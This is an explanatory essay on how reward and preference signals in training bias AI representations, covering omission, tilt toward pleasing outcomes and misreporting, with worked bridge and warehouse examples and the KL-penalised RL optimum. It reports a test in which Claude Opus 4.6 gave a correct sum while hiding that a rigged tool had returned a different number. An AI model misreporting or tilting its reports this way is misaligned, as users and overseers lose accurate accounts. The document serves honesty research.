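# How reward and preference signals shape what AI systems represent, and what this does to their honesty

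## Where value signals enter the training of representations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers in between make up its representation, which encodes the input and whatever the network infers from it. Developers train many of these networks with a value signal, which is any number that scores how good an outcome or an answer is, such as a reward, a utility or a human preference rating. A representation should follow the facts, but training often mixes it with a value signal, which reflects what somebody wants. The concern is that this mixture makes outcomes look more acceptable than they are, either inside the network or in the descriptions people rely on to know what is inside it.

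### Basic concepts

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between taking words in and putting words out. When a model processes the sentence "The city of Paris is in France", each layer produces a list for each word. These lists change with the sentence, whereas the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by, change only during training.

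A loss is a number that measures how bad an output was, and training adjusts a network's weights to reduce it. Suppose a network gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is 0.22 here and would have been 1.61 if the probability had been 0.2. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. If raising one weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is −0.2, and the next training step raises the weight a little. The same step adjusts all the other weights in the same way.

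Different parts of a system often share weights. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, built a small agent that sees a grid from above. One network, the encoder, compresses the picture into a short list of numbers, in some runs only ten. A second network uses that list to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and a third uses it to predict the next state. The prediction error is an auxiliary loss, an extra objective that developers add to shape the representation. Gradients from both errors update the encoder, so an error in estimating reward changes the numbers that the prediction network uses.

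Training on reward needs a different recipe, because a reward does not come with a correct answer attached. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the usual method, the policy gradient, to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the model produces output a in situation s, and Ψ for how good the output turned out to be. The gradient term is the direction of change in the weights that makes the output more likely, and Ψ sets the size and sign of the step. If a chatbot answers "the bridge is fine" and receives +1, training makes that answer more likely, and if it receives −1, training makes it less likely. The formula has no term for truth, so whether the answer is true affects the update only as far as it affects Ψ.

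For chatbots, Ψ often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human comparisons of answers. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that a person will prefer answer i to answer j with probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ is the logistic function. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the chatbot from before reward training and apply a KL penalty, which grows as the chatbot's output probabilities move away from the copy's.

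A probe is a small classifier that reads a single property from a model's activations. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations for simple true statements and for simple false ones, such as "Seattle is in France", then subtracted the false average from the true one. This gave them a direction, and they could classify a new statement as true if its activations lay far along it.

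Translators turn a model's activations into text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. If the activations came from a film review, for instance, the question might be "Is this a positive sentiment?" These oracles learn from questions with known answers, while a natural language autoencoder learns without them. As Anthropic explains it, one copy of the model writes a description of an activation, another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the description counts as good if the rebuilding succeeds. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions can also be wrong, and one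 quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text.

### Four points of entry

A value signal can enter the training of representations as a term in the loss of an encoder or world model, as a reward on outputs, or as a score computed from the system's own internal reading. It can also enter through the labels, ratings and starting examples used to train a probe or translator.

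Value signals enter the training of representations most directly through the loss term. The blog post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* argues that a brain whose vision learned straight from reward would be prone to wishful thinking. If ocean views were rewarded, it would learn to see any view as an ocean. (The author has since dropped that example and warned readers not to treat the whole post as a current opinion.) Fang and Stachenfeld found a milder effect in their agent. When they trained the encoder on the value loss alone, it stretched the part of the representation around the rewarding states and left more of its units silent. Adding the prediction loss made the representation follow the layout of the whole arena better. In a second task, striped corridors led to a reward and corridors with another pattern did not. The share of units in the early layers that respond to the rewarded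 pattern showed a small but statistically significant rise. In both tasks, the encoder represented what was rewarded in more detail, which doesn't exactly make the representation false.

A loss term can also act on a world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen, given a situation and an action. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds such a term. It has the form of the policy gradient above, which makes high-reward actions more likely, but replaces the probability of an action with the probability of the next state. The model therefore learns to predict high-reward outcomes as more likely, whatever the real environment does.

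The bias is meant to encourage exploration, since an agent that overestimates an untried action will try it and learn how good it is. On a standard set of Atari games, it raised the mean score from 97% to 153% of a human reference. In the theory behind the method, the weight on the term shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so the bias fades. The method is therefore reasonable for an agent that keeps testing its own predictions, but a forecast that people act on once and never check doesn't get this correction.

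A reward on outputs scores only the final answer, but its gradient runs back through every layer that helped to produce that answer, including the layers that encode the facts of the case. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten language models before and after reward or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Those that had were spread across the network rather than confined to a part that handles style or manners. A similarly small share of weights had changed in nearly every weight matrix of nearly every layer, except the normalisation layers.

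Reward reaches the shared layers, but Du and colleagues provide some evidence that it does little to disturb how models represent facts. They found that the direction separating true statements from false ones was highly similar before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The places where the models store facts had also barely shifted, though the direction that governs refusals had changed. The statements they tested were simple and unambiguous ones about cities, the sizes of numbers and translations of words, where a false answer would not earn a better rating. The result is therefore only weak evidence about judgements where raters prefer a particular answer.

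The value signal can also be a score computed from the system's own internals. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to make fewer false claims, but checking every claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate that check. One set of probes flags doubtful claims, the model keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and other probes score the retractions and corrections to provide the reward. False claims fell by 58% when the probes also ran at test time and picked the best of 32 attempts. The model itself becoming more accurate accounted for 10 percentage points of that drop.

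Their reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, not the version in training. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the same safeguard in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* when they trained a model to write exercises of the right difficulty. Because the copy cannot change, the model can raise its score only by writing different text. Without the freeze, the reward can change the probe reading it is computed from. It also matters whether the gradient passes through the probe or only through the text.

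Finally, value signals can distort the tool used to read a system's activations without changing the system itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that these tools differ in what they were trained to say about an activation. A label such as "this review is positive" records only a fact, but a rating from someone who prefers reassuring descriptions also reflects that preference, and a tool trained on such ratings learns the preference along with the facts.

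The examples a model first learns to imitate can affect its output even after it is trained on a different objective. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained a model that translates activations into text to imitate summaries by another Claude model, written in short paragraphs with bold headings. They then trained it to write text from which the activations were easier to rebuild. The paragraphs and headings stayed, although this objective does not in itself reward any particular layout. A habit of describing trouble mildly might persist in the same way, but that is an extrapolation from their result.

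There is stronger evidence that a translator can learn to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to work with a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained Activation Oracles on these models' activations, expecting the oracles to become specialists in reading them. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so it was lost between their activations and their answers. The experiment included no value signal, but it shows that training data alone can teach a translator to leave out one particular thing.

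### Omission, tilt and misreport

Value signals that enter at these points can cause three kinds of harm, and one example can show how they differ. Suppose an automated inspector photographs bridges and reports to a city. One photograph shows a hairline crack, and 30% of such cracks turn out to mean structural damage.

In an omission, the representation leaves out facts that don't affect the value signal. Suppose the developers rewarded the inspector for smooth traffic in the week after each visit. Cracks never affected the reward, so the encoder never formed a feature for them. As a result, a cracked bridge produces the same activations as a sound one.

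A tilt shifts predicted probability towards higher-value outcomes. This time the encoder registers the crack, but the value signal penalised expensive outcomes, so training shifted probability away from them. The inspector now puts the chance of damage at 5% because damage is expensive.

A misreport is an inaccurate statement about an accurate internal state. For example, the inspector detects the crack and a probe on its activations reads 30%, but it reports to the city that the bridge is fine.

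Tilt has a simple measure. Write p(o) for the true probability of an outcome, q(o) for the predicted one and V(o) for its value. A prediction leans towards value when

$$\sum_o \big(q(o)-p(o)\big)\,V(o) > 0$$

If a sound bridge is worth 0 and a damaged one −100, the true expected value is −30 and the inspector's is −5, a difference of 25. A bias like this is not necessarily a malfunction. *Mismatched No More* (2021) studies an objective that trains a world model and a policy together on reward. It proves that when events are partly random, the best world model for this objective weights each sequence of events by its true probability times its reward, rather than by its true probability alone. Two outcomes with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, and rewards of 1 and 9, would each get a probability of 50%.

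An inspector with too few training photographs will miss some cracks and imagine others. These mistakes have no preferred direction on the scale of value, so over many bridges the sum above will average out near zero. A single bad forecast therefore doesn't prove a tilt. Even a run of forecasts that all err the same way isn't quite proof, because a dirty lens would hide cracks on every bridge and produce the same overly optimistic reports. To separate the two causes, one can change the values and train again. If missed damage is now penalized far more heavily than needless repairs, a tilt should shrink or reverse, while the dirty lens will go on hiding cracks as before. The same test works for omissions. A network that is too small will also lose details, but if the value signal is responsible, a new signal should change which details go missing.

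Misreports can also arise when no reward visibly encourages them. In a test described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-running tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite an instruction to report results accurately. The translator's descriptions referred to deception only at the point where Claude wrote the number. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's internal features found that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Its belief about the sum was correct, but it misreported what the tool had returned.

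These differences matter for honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie under pressure, separates accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match the truth, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. By that standard, the inspector that calls a cracked bridge fine is dishonest, and a test that compares its statements with its beliefs can catch it. The tilted inspector passes that test because it represents 5% and reports 5%, and the city leaves the bridge open because of its honest report. To find the fault, someone has to compare its forecasts with what later happens to the bridges.

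An omission is worse because neither honesty nor a better reader can recover the missing fact. One reader's failure to find a fact does not prove an omission, as Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles show, since a probe found the secret word. But suppose the fact really is absent, and the cracked bridge x₁ and the sound bridge x₂ give identical activations, E(x₁) = E(x₂). Any probe or translator g that reads only those activations must then give the same answer for both, g(E(x₁)) = g(E(x₂)), however large or carefully trained it is. To find the crack, someone has to go back to the photograph, which still shows it.

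## What a representation trained for value leaves out

Whether a network loses information about the crack in the bridge photograph depends on whether its training requires that information. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents on reward, have worked out fairly precisely what information training on value requires, because they wanted small models that leave out everything else. Their results also show which facts a network can lose without any penalty.

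### Value equivalence

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under that policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Many planning methods find values by repeating one step, the Bellman update, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

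$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;S'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\big[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here s is the present state, A is an action drawn from the policy, and S′ is the next state, which the environment draws with probability p(S′ | s, A). The immediate reward is r(s, A), and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. The function v gives every state a number, usually the current guess at its value, and 𝔼 is the average over the random draws. The new guess for a state is the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. With enough repetitions, the update converges to the true values for that policy from any starting guess.

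An agent rarely knows p and r, so it learns approximations of them, and these give an update of their own, written with a tilde. The learned model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal{V}$$

The definition compares only the results of the updates, so the learned probabilities can differ from the real ones anywhere, as long as the averages are the same.

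The case for training models this way rests on their limited capacity. The usual method, maximum likelihood, fits the model that gives the highest probability to the observed transitions. A model too small to capture them all has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others, regardless of which ones matter to a decision. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can then miss an available model that would have been exactly right for the policies and functions in use. They also compared the two methods on small tasks, such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Using data collected by acting at random, they trained one model by maximum likelihood and another to reduce the gap between the two Bellman updates, then planned with each and ran the resulting policies in the real task. The value-equivalent models did better, especially under the tightest limits on model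 size. An older method, value-aware model learning, starts from a similar premise but minimises the worst error over a set of value functions.

How much a value-equivalent model can get wrong depends on the set of policies and the set of functions used to define equivalence. Every extra policy or function adds a condition the model must meet. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities can vary in at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. For example, with ten states, two actions and two policies, five functions leave up to 100 dimensions of freedom, while ten functions leave none, so only the true model qualifies.

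In practice, though, planning uses value functions, which depend on the reward, rather than arbitrary functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives a second definition, in which a model is proper value equivalent if it gives each policy in Π the same value function as the environment does. Even if Π contains every possible policy, models other than the true one can meet this condition. The paper proves that if a state has two parts, x and y, and its value depends only on x, a model can give y any behaviour without making the agent's plans worse. When a model gets every policy's value right, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment, so the agent's reward would never reveal that the model is wrong about y.

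### Crates that always pass inspection

Suppose a system orders crates for a warehouse at a cost of 0.8 each. Each crate has a 70% chance of arriving intact and otherwise arrives broken. A conveyor belt then carries it to an inspector who checks only the label. Every crate passes, which earns the system 1, and the episode ends. The system's actions can't change anything after a crate arrives, so intact and broken crates both have a value of 1 under every policy.

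With γ at 0.9, the true update for ordering a crate is −0.8 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.1. A model in which crates never break gives the same update, −0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and so does a model in which they always break. Training on value therefore leaves out how often crates break, without favouring optimism or pessimism. A function that scored broken crates 1 and everything else 0 would expose the error, since the true update would be −0.53 and the model in which crates never break would give −0.8, but no policy in this warehouse has that value function.

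An encoder trained on the same reward can give both kinds of crate the same activations. If it does, no probe can tell them apart, as with the cracked and sound bridges. Given one of each, a probe for "broken" would do no better than chance at picking out the broken one. The reward doesn't require the encoder to merge the two, and a network may keep them apart for other reasons.

Now suppose customers complain about broken crates, and each complaint gives a reward of −0.5 one step after the inspection. A broken crate is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The true update for ordering falls to −0.8 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.55), or about −0.02, but the cheerful model still gives 0.1 and would keep ordering. This error reduces reward, so training pushes the model to correct it. An encoder that merges the two kinds of crate can no longer predict their values.

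Even so, the model recovers only part of the truth. Suppose there is a third kind of crate, smashed, which never arrives but would bring a complaint costing 1 and so have a value of 0.1. A model that predicts 15% smashed crates and no broken ones gives an average value of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.865. The true average, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.55, is also 0.865. This model is value equivalent for every policy, although it is wrong about how many crates are damaged and how badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value equivalent model as correct on value "even when it is wrong on the full observation distribution". The error is harmless while the model is used only to place orders, but if the warehouse manager asks it what state the crates are in, the answer will be false.

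MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns its representation and its world model together, and much of its training consists of matching values. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also limits its error as measured by proper value equivalence. But MuZero only approximates proper value equivalence, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that its model is poor at evaluating policies it has not seen. During play, MuZero's search partly avoids this problem by favouring actions for which the model is more accurate. That would not help someone who used the model to evaluate a very different plan.

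*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses of MuZero's type, as researchers normally use them, do not always lead to the correct model and value function. The warehouse with complaints shows one way a loss on values can go wrong. Suppose the loss is the squared difference in value between one crate drawn from the model and one real crate. The true model has an average loss of about 0.085, because two random crates often differ. A model that always produces the same crate, worth 0.865, has a loss of only about 0.043. Training would therefore replace a real mixture of good and bad outcomes with an average outcome that never occurs. The paper proposes corrections and finds that deterministic models can be enough for accurate values, but that calibrated random ones still have an advantage.

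### Forecasts trained on decisions

Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to forecasting. It trains a forecast on the quality of the decision that follows from it, instead of on the forecast's accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, defines the loss as

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

where c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the forecast, and w*(ĉ) is the decision that would be best if the forecast were right. The loss, also known as regret, is the real cost of that decision minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. The forecast affects it only through the decision.

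A battery that wastes no energy and pays no fees can buy a unit of electricity in one hour at a true price of 30 and sell it in the next at 50, earning 20. A forecast of 60 and 100 leads to the same schedule and the same profit, so its decision loss is zero even though both forecast prices are double the true ones. Liu states the general rule that multiplying a forecast by any positive number leaves this loss unchanged. The loss is also flat almost everywhere, because a small change in a forecast usually changes no decision, so developers tend to train on smoother substitutes.

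The method can still be the better choice when the forecasting model is too simple for the data. In one of Liu's examples, a driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost and a road whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. A driver who relies on the straight line that best fits the cost data will switch roads at the wrong point. A line with a worse overall fit puts the switch at the right point because it is accurate where the decision changes. When the model can represent the true relationship, ordinary training for accuracy can learn it more efficiently, because the decision loss ignores much of the information in the data.

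Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, studied what happens to the price level in practice, using a simulated battery and real prices from the Indian electricity market. The battery loses 15% of its energy in each cycle and ends every day at the charge it started with. If every price rises by k, the profit of a schedule changes by

$$-k\,(1-\eta)\,T$$

where η is the battery's efficiency, 0.85 here, and T is the energy it charges during the day. A schedule that charges 5 megawatt-hours (MWh) earns 750 rupees less if all prices rise by 1,000 rupees per MWh. So does any other schedule that charges the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The decision loss therefore contains very little information about the price level.

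The forecasts drifted far in this nearly flat direction. With 150 training steps at each update, the average forecast in the first year was about 2,450 rupees per MWh too high, in a market that capped prices at 12,000 and later at 10,000. With 5,000 steps the error fell to about 430, so most of the original error came from unfinished training. The loss also slightly favoured high prices. A higher price level makes charging look more expensive, which discourages trades based on forecast errors and so works like a safety margin. Neither cause has to do with high prices benefiting the battery's owner.

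Most of the harm from the wrong level came from a later step that looks harmless. Real prices can't exceed the cap, so an operator may lower any forecast above the cap to match it. Mukherjee and Panda give an example with true prices of 5 and 10, a forecast of 7 and 14, a cap of 10 and trading costs of 4. The original forecast has a gap of 7, so the battery trades and earns 1, which is the true gap of 5 minus the costs. Capping changes the forecast to 7 and 10. The gap of 3 doesn't cover the costs, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing, even though the mean squared error improves from 10 to 2.

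Their remedy, anchoring, takes the level from a separate model that someone has trained for accuracy:

$$\tilde u = u - \bar u + \hat L$$

Here u is the list of prices from the decision-trained model, ū is its daily average, and L̂ is the separate model's estimate of that average. Adding a constant to every price in u now changes nothing, so training can't learn to shift all the prices up or down together. In the first year, anchoring reduced regret from 655,000 to 486,000 rupees per megawatt of battery capacity. Over the next three years, when the drift had largely faded, it made almost no difference (309,000 without it and 310,000 with it). A plain average of three statistical forecasts beat every decision-focused version in both periods, though the researchers had chosen that average partly based on earlier work with the same data. In a German market where prices never reached their limits,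 the forecast level barely moved and anchoring did not matter.

Anchoring corrects a forecast that is shifted, but not one that is stretched. If the separate model estimates the average price as 40, a forecast of 70 and 90 becomes 30 and 50, which is correct. The doubled forecast of 60 and 100 becomes 20 and 60, which has the correct average but still has twice the correct price gap. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) limits such stretching by starting from an accurate forecast and letting decision training change each number by no more than a set percentage. With a limit of 10%, a forecast of 30 and 50 could rise to 33 and 55 at most. Both methods get the missing information from a model trained for accuracy, because the decision loss can't provide it.

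### What auxiliary losses restore

Anchoring requires someone to know in advance which fact the main loss leaves out. A predictive auxiliary loss is less specific, since it trains the representation to support predictions of whatever comes next. In the agent that Fang and Stachenfeld built, this loss has two parts. One penalises the gap between the predicted and actual encodings of the next state. An encoder could reduce that gap to zero by giving every state the same encoding, so the other part pushes the encodings of randomly chosen states apart.

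All versions of the agent learned to find the reward if the encoding was large enough, but the version trained with the predictive loss could do so with a smaller one. Pushing states apart was not enough to bring this benefit. Fang and Stachenfeld then froze the encoder, moved the reward to a new place and retrained only the network that estimates value. Agents whose encoders had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster. This is a useful test for omissions, because a new goal may depend on facts that were irrelevant to the old one. The advantage in learning the original task disappeared as the researchers made the environment more random, so prediction protects less against omissions where the future is hard to predict.

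Some auxiliary losses restore much less. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to imagine the encodings of future states, then compare the values of the imagined and real states:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\big[Q(\hat z,a)-\bar Q(\tilde z,a)\big]^2$$

Q is the estimated value of taking action a, ẑ is the imagined encoding and z̃ is the real one. The bar marks a target value. For the action taken, this target comes partly from the rewards that followed. Agents trained this way learned Atari games and simulated control tasks from less experience. In the original warehouse, however, an imagined intact crate and a real broken one have the same value, so the loss doesn't penalize confusing them. Yue and colleagues also keep a loss on the encodings themselves, but their reason is that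 value estimates are poor early in training. They regard much of the other visual detail as a distraction.

Training the network to predict encodings might not restore the information about the broken crate either. In the original warehouse both kinds of crate have the same future, so the network can predict what comes next without telling them apart. A loss that pushes states apart could separate them, and so could one that requires the network to rebuild the camera image. The test is whether confusing the two crates raises the auxiliary loss, and a developer can apply it to any fact that people will later want to read from the system.

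### Networks that keep more than value requires

Networks trained on value can make these omissions, but they do not always do so. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, simulated an experiment in which mice smell an odour and receive a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials bring no reward, and no cue during the wait indicates which trials these are. An ideal observer would hold a belief, meaning a probability for each of the task's 25 hidden states, and would raise the probability that no reward was coming as the wait went on.

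The researchers trained recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, to predict only future reward. The networks never received the hidden states or the ideal beliefs. Yet a linear readout of their activity explained 61% of the variation in those beliefs in the version where reward always came, up from 38% before training, and 67% in the version where it sometimes did not, up from 41%.

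This fits with the crate example, because the hidden states in these tasks differ in value. The correct prediction of future reward is a weighted sum of the beliefs:

$$V_t=\sum_k V(k)\,b_t(k)$$

where b_t(k) is the probability of hidden state k at time t and V(k) is the value of that state. A network that ignored the chance of an empty trial would predict too much reward near the end of the wait.

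But the larger networks kept more information about the beliefs than their task required. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could predict value accurately, although their activity matched the beliefs much less well. Limited capacity therefore seems to be a large part of why networks lose facts, which fits the capacity argument for value equivalence. This is mildly reassuring for large modern networks, though the experiment used at most 100 units and very simple tasks.

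The networks scored high even before training, which is a reason for caution about readouts in general. A random network's activity retains traces of recent inputs, and with a suitable random start and enough units, a fitted readout can recover beliefs from those traces. Changes in activity over time were a better guide to what training had done. After an odour, the ideal beliefs returned to their resting state in about 15 steps, while the best untrained networks took about 200. In the trained networks, the effect of an odour lasted longer than the effect of a reward, as it does in the ideal beliefs.

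*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) provides more direct evidence that value training removes facts. It measured how much information networks' activity carried about the ideal beliefs as the networks learned the values of actions. During training, this information increased for variables that mattered to good control and decreased for irrelevant ones.

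Together these results suggest that value training tends to keep a fact if it changes the expected reward under the policies the training covers and the network has room for it. A fact that does not affect value may persist in a large network, but nothing in the training preserves it, and it is most likely to be lost when capacity is tight. Hennig and colleagues raise the possibility that facts about situations the agent rarely visits are instead missing because the network has too little experience to form beliefs about them.

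Training on a wider range of goals should help. Hennig and colleagues point out that full beliefs are enough for any task in the same environment, so they would suit an animal that looks for water one day and food the next. However, the researchers did not test networks on several goals at once. In the original warehouse, training on more policies would not restore the distinction between broken and intact crates, because both are worth 1 under every policy. Adding a second task that depends on breakage, such as reselling the empty crates, would restore it.

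## How a utility term moves a prediction

A model that leaves out broken crates makes errors in no particular direction. Its predictions become biased towards good outcomes when training rewards predicting them, whether or not they occur. A short calculation shows how large this bias is.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome is drawn from. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

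Some natural-looking scoring rules fail this test. Suppose a bridge with a deep crack has a 20% chance of being sound, and an inspector's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, a forecast of 20% scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, but a forecast of 0% scores 0.8. The rule therefore rewards the inspector for overstating its confidence.

The log score, which is the loss from the rain example with its sign reversed, avoids this problem. If the bridge is sound with probability p and the inspector reports q, the expected score and its slope are

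$$S(q)=p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q),\qquad S'(q)=\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is p. The Alignment Forum's entry *Scoring Rules* notes that the forecasting site Metaculus bases all its scores on this rule. Maximum likelihood maximises the same score over the training data, so a model trained this way should match the true frequencies, given enough data and capacity.

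### A bonus for good news

Now suppose the developers add a bonus of k times q, so that the inspector earns more for giving "sound" a higher probability. The slope of the expected score rises by k. Setting it to zero and multiplying by q(1 − q) gives the condition for the new optimum:

$$p-q+k\,q(1-q)=0$$

This is a quadratic equation in q, and its solution between 0 and 1 is

$$q=\frac{-(1-k)+\sqrt{(1-k)^2+4kp}}{2k}$$

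If the true chance that the bridge is sound is p = 0.2, a bonus of k = 0.1 moves the inspector's best forecast to about 0.217. With k = 1, the best forecast is the square root of p, about 0.447, which is more than twice the true chance.

When k is small, q stays close to p, and replacing q(1 − q) with p(1 − p) in the condition gives

$$q\approx p+k\,p(1-p)$$

The shift is largest at p = 0.5, where the evidence favours neither outcome, and zero where the outcome is certain. With k = 0.1, a forecast of 50% rises by about 2.5 percentage points and a forecast of 99% by only 0.1. A small bonus therefore mainly distorts forecasts in doubtful cases, where people need them most.

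With a larger bonus of k = 1, the forecast shifts most at p = 0.25, and a 1% chance is forecast as 10%. Above k = 1, the best forecast gives some probability even to an impossible good outcome. If p is 0 and k is 2, for example, the best forecast is 50%.

A small tilt is hard to detect with ordinary measures of accuracy. In the bridge example, k = 0.1 lowers the expected log score by less than 0.001, from −0.5004 to −0.5013. A city that counted outcomes would need about 2,200 similar bridges before the gap between 20% and 21.7% reached two standard errors. With k = 1, the score falls by 0.135, which is much easier to notice.

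The distortion arises because the bonus depends on the forecast. Suppose the city instead pays the inspector k whenever a bridge turns out to be sound, whatever the inspector predicted. The expected payment is kp, which doesn't contain q, so the best forecast is still p. (An inspector that could also repair bridges would now have a reason to repair them, which is presumably what the city wants.)

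### The exponential form

A related objective gives a simpler formula that recurs throughout the literature. Give each outcome o a utility U(o), and choose the prediction q that maximises

$$k\sum_o q(o)\,U(o)-\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they separate. Moving the utility inside the logarithm turns the whole objective into

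$$-\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)\,e^{kU(o)}}$$

Dividing p(o)e^{kU(o)} by its sum over all outcomes, Z, makes it a probability distribution. Apart from the constant ln Z, the objective is then minus the KL divergence of q from that distribution, so it is highest when the two are equal:

$$q(o)=\frac{p(o)\,e^{kU(o)}}{Z}$$

If a good outcome has utility U and a bad one has utility 0, the utility term multiplies the odds of the good outcome by e^{kU}. In the bridge example, the good outcome has a probability of 0.2, so its odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With kU = 1, the odds rise to about 0.68, a probability of about 0.405. The table compares the two formulas.

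| True chance of the good outcome | Linear bonus, k = 0.1 | Linear bonus, k = 1 | Exponential form, kU = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 21.7% | 44.7% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

For small bonuses the two forms agree, since the exponential form also shifts the forecast by about kU × p(1 − p). They differ most for unlikely outcomes, because the exponential form multiplies p and so leaves an outcome with zero probability at zero, however much anyone wants it. The tilted inspector that put a 30% chance of damage at 5% would fit the exponential form with kU at about 2.1.

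Someone who knows k and the utilities can reverse this tilt by multiplying each probability by e^{−kU} and rescaling, which takes 0.405 back to 0.2. This kind of calculation can't restore an omitted fact, and it reverses the tilt only if training reached the optimum. People who read a forecast also rarely know which utilities influenced it.

### Language models and the KL penalty

Developers who train a chatbot on reward with a KL penalty use the same objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) writes it as

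$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by β gives the previous objective with k = 1/β and with the starting model in place of the true probabilities. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

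*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) gives the same derivation for models that answer questions about images. Training algorithms used in practice only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

Suppose that before reward training, a chatbot answers "the bridge is sound" 20% of the time and "the bridge may be damaged" 80% of the time. Raters like good news, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. The optimal chatbot then gives the reassuring answer 40.5% of the time with β = 1 and 99.98% of the time with β = 0.1. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the starting model could give.

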